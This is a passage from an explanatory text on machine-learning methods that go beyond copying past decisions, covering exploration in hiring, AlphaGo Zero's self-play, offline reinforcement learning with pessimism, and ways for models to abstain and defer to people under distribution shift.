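In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and about 10% of those interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then ran them on applications from 2018 and early 2019. Each model estimated the probability that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them, and kept learning from new results.

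The supervised model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model picked those with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the company has interviewed 400 applicants of a common type and hired 120 of them (30%), and has interviewed ten of a rare type and hired two (20%). The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved each figure, is 2.3 percentage points for the common type and 12.6 for the rare one. If the bonus is two standard errors, the common type scores 34.6% and the rare type 45.3%, so the exploring model interviews more of the rare type. If the company then hires 20 out of 100 of them, their score falls to 28% and the model goes back to the common type. The supervised model would have stayed with the common type, so the company would never have found out if the rare type's true hiring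 rate was 40%.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees the company hires |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models found far more people the company would hire than its recruiters did, but the supervised model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees. The exploring model interviewed Black and Hispanic applicants at well above their 13% share of the pool, because it gave them a bonus for being from groups with few people in the data. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex from the models, the share of Black, Hispanic and female interviewees still rose compared with the recruiters' choices.

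The hire rates for the two models are estimates, because hiring outcomes are selective labels too. The researchers inferred the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar features. This inference is more believable here than in bail, because the recruiters saw little that the data lacked and never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones. If the recruiters had been using private information well, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better.

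The simulation also limited exploration, because the exploring model could learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed. It got no results for the kinds of people they never chose. The label was whether the company hired the applicant, which is another human decision. Exploration therefore corrected the recruiters' choices by the interviewers' standard, and any prejudice the two groups shared would remain. Job performance would be a better standard, but the company had ratings for only a few of the people it hired. In that small group, both models' scores tracked later ratings and promotions better than the scores from a model of the recruiters' choices did.

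A company that adopted Li and colleagues' method would be experimenting on its applicants, though the study itself did not experiment on anyone. By their estimates, 100 interviews would produce 27 hires instead of 32. Some applicants would, without being asked, lose an interview to a candidate whose prospects were less certain. Still, a person interviewed partly so that the company can learn something gets a real chance at the job. Exploration is harder to defend in bail decisions, because a court that releases someone it believes to be dangerous in order to get better data puts a possible victim at risk. An untested drug dose puts the patient at risk, which is why researchers ask for consent in medical trials. Exploration is easiest to justify where a mistake wastes an hour of somebody's time, as in an interview.

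### Learning to win instead of learning to agree

Exploration still needs some measure of a good result. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a reward specified by the developer. Training searches for the policy that yields the most reward, whether or not anyone has ever acted that way.

The cleanest comparison with imitation comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that knew the rules and started by playing at random. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

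1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and this search usually favours better moves than the network alone would.
2. The developers' software records each position, how the search divided its attention among the moves, and who won.
3. The software adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner, and the improved network guides the next round of games.

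For each position, the loss is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ πₐ ln *p*ₐ,

plus a penalty for large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game (1 or −1), *v* is the predicted result, πₐ is the search's probability for move *a*, and *p*ₐ is the network's. The second term is log loss, the same penalty that trains a model to copy a committee. AlphaGo Zero is therefore also an imitator, but it imitates a stronger version of itself. The search is stronger because it looks ahead, and the results of finished games keep its judgments tied to winning.

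Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict moves from records of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, and at first it played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A developer who chose the network that better predicted experts' moves in held-out games would have picked the weaker player.

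After playing 4.9 million games against itself over 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In its self-play, it rediscovered standard professional corner sequences, then played previously unknown variations more often. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

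Human data doesn't have to be a limit, though. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and handcrafted features, and it beat top professionals 60–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. So either the human games or the handcrafted features held Master back, but training on reward made both programs much stronger than the people in the records.

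Go is unusually well suited to this because its rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games at no risk to anyone, and the winner is clear. A hospital has no simulator that reliably predicts how a patient will respond to a new treatment, and a wargame's designer has to invent the consequences of each move, as Payne did.

### Rewards from old records

When a model can't practise by trial and error, a developer can try to train it using the rewards in existing records. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting in which people or machines collect the data once and the policy takes no action until training is over. Unlike behaviour cloning, which also works from fixed records, offline reinforcement learning uses what followed each decision.

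Many of these methods learn a value for each action in each situation, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. If we ignore the usual discount on later rewards, the best achievable value satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The value of action *a* in situation *s* is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation, *s*′, averaged over the possible next situations. The equation uses the best next action even if the person in the record chose a different one, so the method can combine the good parts of different people's decisions.

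Suppose half of a hospital's doctors start patients on drug A, which always leaves them stable, and then send them home early. Of these patients, 60% recover. The other doctors use drug B, which leaves only half of their patients stable. They keep the stable ones in for another week, and 90% of those recover, compared with 30% of the rest, so their overall recovery rate is also 60%. A policy that copies the more common decision will send stable patients home, because doctors did so with two thirds of them. The equation instead assigns a value of 0.9 to keeping a stable patient in. Drug A always leads to a stable patient, so its value is also 0.9, and the policy becomes drug A followed by an extra week, a combination that no doctor in the records used.

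This could be a real discovery or a mistake. If drug B stabilises only the hardier patients, the 90% applies only to them, and drug A's patients would do worse after the same week in hospital. The records can't show which is true because they include no patients who had both drug A and the week in hospital. *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) points out that offline reinforcement learning requires predicting what would have happened after a different action, and that it has no real equivalent of the held-out test in supervised learning.

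Actions that nobody tried cause a more systematic error. Their values come only from the network's extrapolation, and *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that these values can be arbitrarily wrong. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the method looks for the highest value. Suppose a familiar treatment is worth 60 and five untried ones are each worth 50, and the network's estimate for each untried treatment is 20 too high or 20 too low with equal probability. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the five gets an estimate of 70, and the policy will then choose it over the familiar treatment. The equation also passes the inflated value back to every earlier decision that could lead to that treatment. A program that could practise would try the treatment, get 50 and correct its estimate, but an offline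 program can't do this before it treats real patients.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that have little data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several versions. Some keep the new policy close to the one that produced the records. Others train several models to predict the outcome of each action and penalise actions for which the predictions differ.

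Suppose 400 patients received one treatment and 60% recovered, while five received another and four recovered. Subtracting two standard errors from each recovery rate gives 55% for the first and 44% for the second, so a pessimistic policy chooses the first. The exploring model in the hiring study would have added two standard errors instead and chosen the second. Exploring makes sense if somebody will observe the result and use it. Otherwise, the pessimistic choice is reasonable because it avoids a risk that nobody will learn from.

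Pessimism pulls the policy towards past behaviour. The policy can choose the best of what people often did, and combine steps they often took, but it can't recommend something that no one tried. If every doctor in the archive gave the same treatment, a policy that has to stay close to the archive can only recommend that treatment.

The advantage of offline reinforcement learning over copying therefore depends on the records. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in theory and in tests on robot tasks, mazes and Atari games. Offline reinforcement learning did significantly better when rewards were rare or the data came from noisy decision-makers. The paper also shows that a policy trained this way on sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can beat a clone of an expert, especially over long horizons. This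 fits Cowgill's argument about inconsistent decisions, and it means the method has least to offer where everyone has always done the same thing, which is where people worry most about a model repeating the past.

### Permission not to answer

All of these methods still produce an answer for every case. A model could instead pass some cases to a person. This matters because no method can guarantee correct answers if new cases can differ from old ones in any way. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. Some new cases may be so unlike the old ones that the data contain no clue to the answer. And even a model that is right on 99.9% of familiar cases gets some wrong, so if the new cases are all copies of a case it gets wrong, its accuracy is zero. This can happen deliberately, when a spammer finds a message that gets past a filter and keeps sending it,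 or by accident, when a new disease produces thousands of similar scans that the model misreads.

Allowing the model to abstain deals with the first problem but not the second, because each repeated case may look perfectly ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also give the model a batch of new cases without their answers. Their framework is called PQ learning, after *P*, the distribution of the old cases, and *Q*, the distribution of the new ones. A method succeeds if, with high probability,

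(share of *P* it declines to answer) + (share of *Q* it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

The first term keeps the model from avoiding mistakes by never answering. The formula sets no fixed limit on how many new cases the model can decline, because the model should sometimes decline nearly all of them.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the old cases in the ordinary way.
2. Search for a rival model of the same form that agrees with the first on the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
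3. Decline to answer every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rival remains.

If a model of this form can express the true rule, then the true rule is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with the first model on nearly all the old cases, because the first model fits them. If the first model were wrong about many of the new cases it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases, and the search would have continued. The algorithm therefore does not need to identify which rival is the true rule.

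Suppose blockades and border clashes always occurred together in the archive, and the first model relies on blockades. If many new crises involve a blockade without a clash, Rejectron will find a second model that relies on clashes and give no answer for those crises.

The guarantee requires much more data than ordinary learning does. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many examples, compared with about ten times as many in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid an increase of this kind. They also warn against using PQ learning when the training data leave out a group of people. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might decline to answer for most dark-skinned people, which could itself be harmful. In that case they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning.

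### Stopping partway through a task

Goel and colleagues extended this approach to successive decisions in their 2026 work on selective imitation. The model receives a record of the situations an expert encountered and the actions they took in an old environment. From the new environment, it receives only the situations the expert encountered. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where a good driver went but not how they turned the wheel.

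The developer picks one policy that fits the old records and a small set of others, called validators, that fit them equally well. The chosen policy acts as long as every validator would do the same, and stops at the first disagreement. For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, Goel and colleagues prove that the policy will rarely stop in the old environment and that its mistakes before stopping in the new one will cause little loss. Halving the bounds on both the chance of stopping and the loss takes about four times as many recorded episodes. The number of validators doesn't grow with the length of an episode, and neither does the number of episodes needed, as long as the total possible loss stays the same and the policy uses the same rule at every step. For experts whose choices vary, the policy adds up small disagreements and stops when the total passes a limit.

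They tested a simplified version in five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations each, and let the expert take over whenever the policy stopped. In the pendulum task, for example, the new pendulum was 40% heavier. The second column of the table shows how much of the gap this arrangement closed between a policy that never stops and the expert.

| Task | Gap closed in the new environment | Episodes stopped in the old environment |
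|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| Bipedal Walker | 51% | 1.6% |

The results support stopping on disagreement more strongly than they support this way of choosing validators, because validators picked at random did about as well in every task except the pendulum. The method also needs validators that can disagree. In an easy version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every recorded situation, so policies retrained on those records all agreed and never stopped. When the researchers gave the walking robot a single shove at the start, stopping recovered nothing, because the situations that followed looked like familiar ones.

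Two requirements limit where people can use this method. Someone must already have recorded the expert in the new environment, which rules out situations that no expert has faced. The expert must also be able to take over at any moment without any loss. A driver who has been reading for an hour, or an official woken in the night, might not be able to do that.

### Making caution the default

Kang and colleagues found a simpler way to get a model to abstain. It uses the tendency of neural networks to fall back on one constant answer when an input is unfamiliar. They changed the training task so that this constant answer was to abstain. The network predicted the reward for each possible choice, rather than which of ten classes a picture belonged to. The reward was +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the training data, the reward for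 naming any one class was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As pictures became less familiar, the network's predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and stayed near 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often.

An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it keeps guessing. Kang and colleagues compared this approach with a model that predicts rewards, using four sets of images. The two earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward-predicting model earned increasingly more than the classifier as the pictures became less familiar.

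For familiar cases, if the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. For unfamiliar cases, the default depends on how varied the past decisions were. In the archive where the committee refused 80% of applicants, always refusing earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, the same as abstaining. If the committee had refused 90%, refusing would earn 0.5, and the model would refuse an unfamiliar file by default. In the peacetime sensor records, the right answer is always "no attack", so that answer earns +1 every time and no penalty for wrong answers would change the default. The developer would have to add simulated attacks or increase the reward for abstaining.

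### Unusual inputs and changed answers

Rejectron, selective imitation and cautious defaults all depend on new inputs looking different from the training data, so they can't detect pure concept shift, in which only the rule for deciding changes. Goldwasser and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes an unchanged rule, and Kang and colleagues make the same assumption. After Michigan dropped the GRE, a high score would have looked as familiar as before, so it would not have caused a model trained on the old decisions to abstain.

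Even when the inputs change, unfamiliarity is a poor measure of error. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets small language models choose from a list of options or abstain. An early version treated distance from the familiar data as a sign of likely error, which worked for some shifts and failed for others. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and some familiar-looking ones got confident wrong answers. They switched to a score based mainly on the model's own uncertainty, and set the threshold for answering on cases with known answers. They aimed to keep errors below 10% of the questions answered, and missed this target in three to five of 27 tests on shifted data. When they used a simpler score, the probability of the model's top answer, they missed it in five to 15. They state that no threshold can be guaranteed for a kind of shift it wasn't set on.

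Tracking how often the model gave each answer caught 95% to 99% of shifts in how common each right answer was, which alarms based on confidence or unusual inputs had missed. But under pure concept shift, the model receives the same inputs and gives the same answers as before, so this alarm would miss the shift too, and somebody has to check some of the answers to detect it.

### Changing which records count

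If the right answers have changed, the most direct remedy is to change the data. A developer can give some records more weight in training, drop old ones, or collect new ones and retrain.

Weighting records by their features, as Ulichney and Coston did to estimate errors at a new hospital, helps with covariate shift. When a simple model can't fit every kind of case, the weights affect which kinds it fits best. But they can't change the best prediction for any one kind of case. In the example of 100 identical files, all 100 would get the same weight, so the best prediction would still be an 80% chance of refusal. Weights could change that prediction only if they differed between files that look the same, for example by date.

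In the hospital where new criteria cut the share of patients given a diagnosis from 95% to 5%, weighting all records equally gave an estimate of 86% after one year. If each year's records count half as much as the following year's, the estimate is 50% after one year and 28% after two. If the hospital drops all records from before the change, the estimate is 5% immediately.

Old records are still useful when nothing has changed. Halving the weights every year leaves the equivalent of about three years of data, however long the archive is. Keeping one year out of ten makes the margin of error about three times as wide, which hardly matters for a common illness but could make the estimate useless for one that the hospital sees four times a year. Dropping old records works best when someone knows when the rule changed and which cases it affected, as when a university abolishes a test. That information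 is missing when a committee's tastes drift over a decade.

A developer who expects a change can also alter past records instead of waiting for new ones. Cheng and colleagues describe ways to transform past data into the distribution that a decision needs, or into a difficult one for testing a plan. In the simplest case, a shop that expects demand to rise by 40 units adds 40 to every past demand figure before deciding how much to order. The altered records are hypothetical data, and their accuracy depends on the forecast.

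Retraining a model on new cases can make it worse at things it already does well. To limit this, Saeed and colleagues mixed in stored examples from earlier periods and accepted an update only if it did significantly better on new cases held out from training and lost at most five percentage points of accuracy on old ones. On the smaller of their two main models, this gave 70.5% accuracy, better than all the alternatives they tried. On the larger one, these conditions were too strict, and the model ended 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the alternatives.

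Replaying old examples makes sense if their answers are still right and only the new cases are different. Under concept shift, replaying them would teach the model the abolished rule again, and the second test would count forgetting that rule as damage.

New data also have to include the cases whose answers have changed. If a company never interviews a certain kind of applicant, it won't notice if they become better qualified. In simulations where applicants' prospects changed over time, Li and colleagues found that models that explored learned about the changes more effectively. Without exploration or data on outcomes, a model retrained on recent decisions just copies what people do now. DAgger also copies people's decisions, because it collects the expert's answers in new situations but still treats them as correct.

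### What each method needs

| Method | Outcomes | Freedom to experiment | A stated goal | A person to defer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Yes, from each new trial | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning by practice | Yes, but a simulator can supply them | Yes, in the simulator | Yes | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes, in the records | No | Yes | No |
| Abstention | No | No | Only the cost of a mistake | Yes |
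| Reweighting or retraining on recent decisions | No | No | No | Yes, to make the new decisions |

An organisation can combine the methods, but they lead to different actions on an unfamiliar case. Given an unusual job application, an exploring model would tend to offer an interview, a pessimistic policy would do whatever the company had usually done, and a model with a cautious default would pass the file to a recruiter. A company can use any of these methods. A court can use recorded outcomes and refer hard cases to a judge, but it has little freedom to experiment. A government in a nuclear crisis has no recorded outcomes for untried responses and can't run trials, and its goals may conflict. The remaining option is for the model to abstain and return the decision to officials, who may have less than half an hour to make it.
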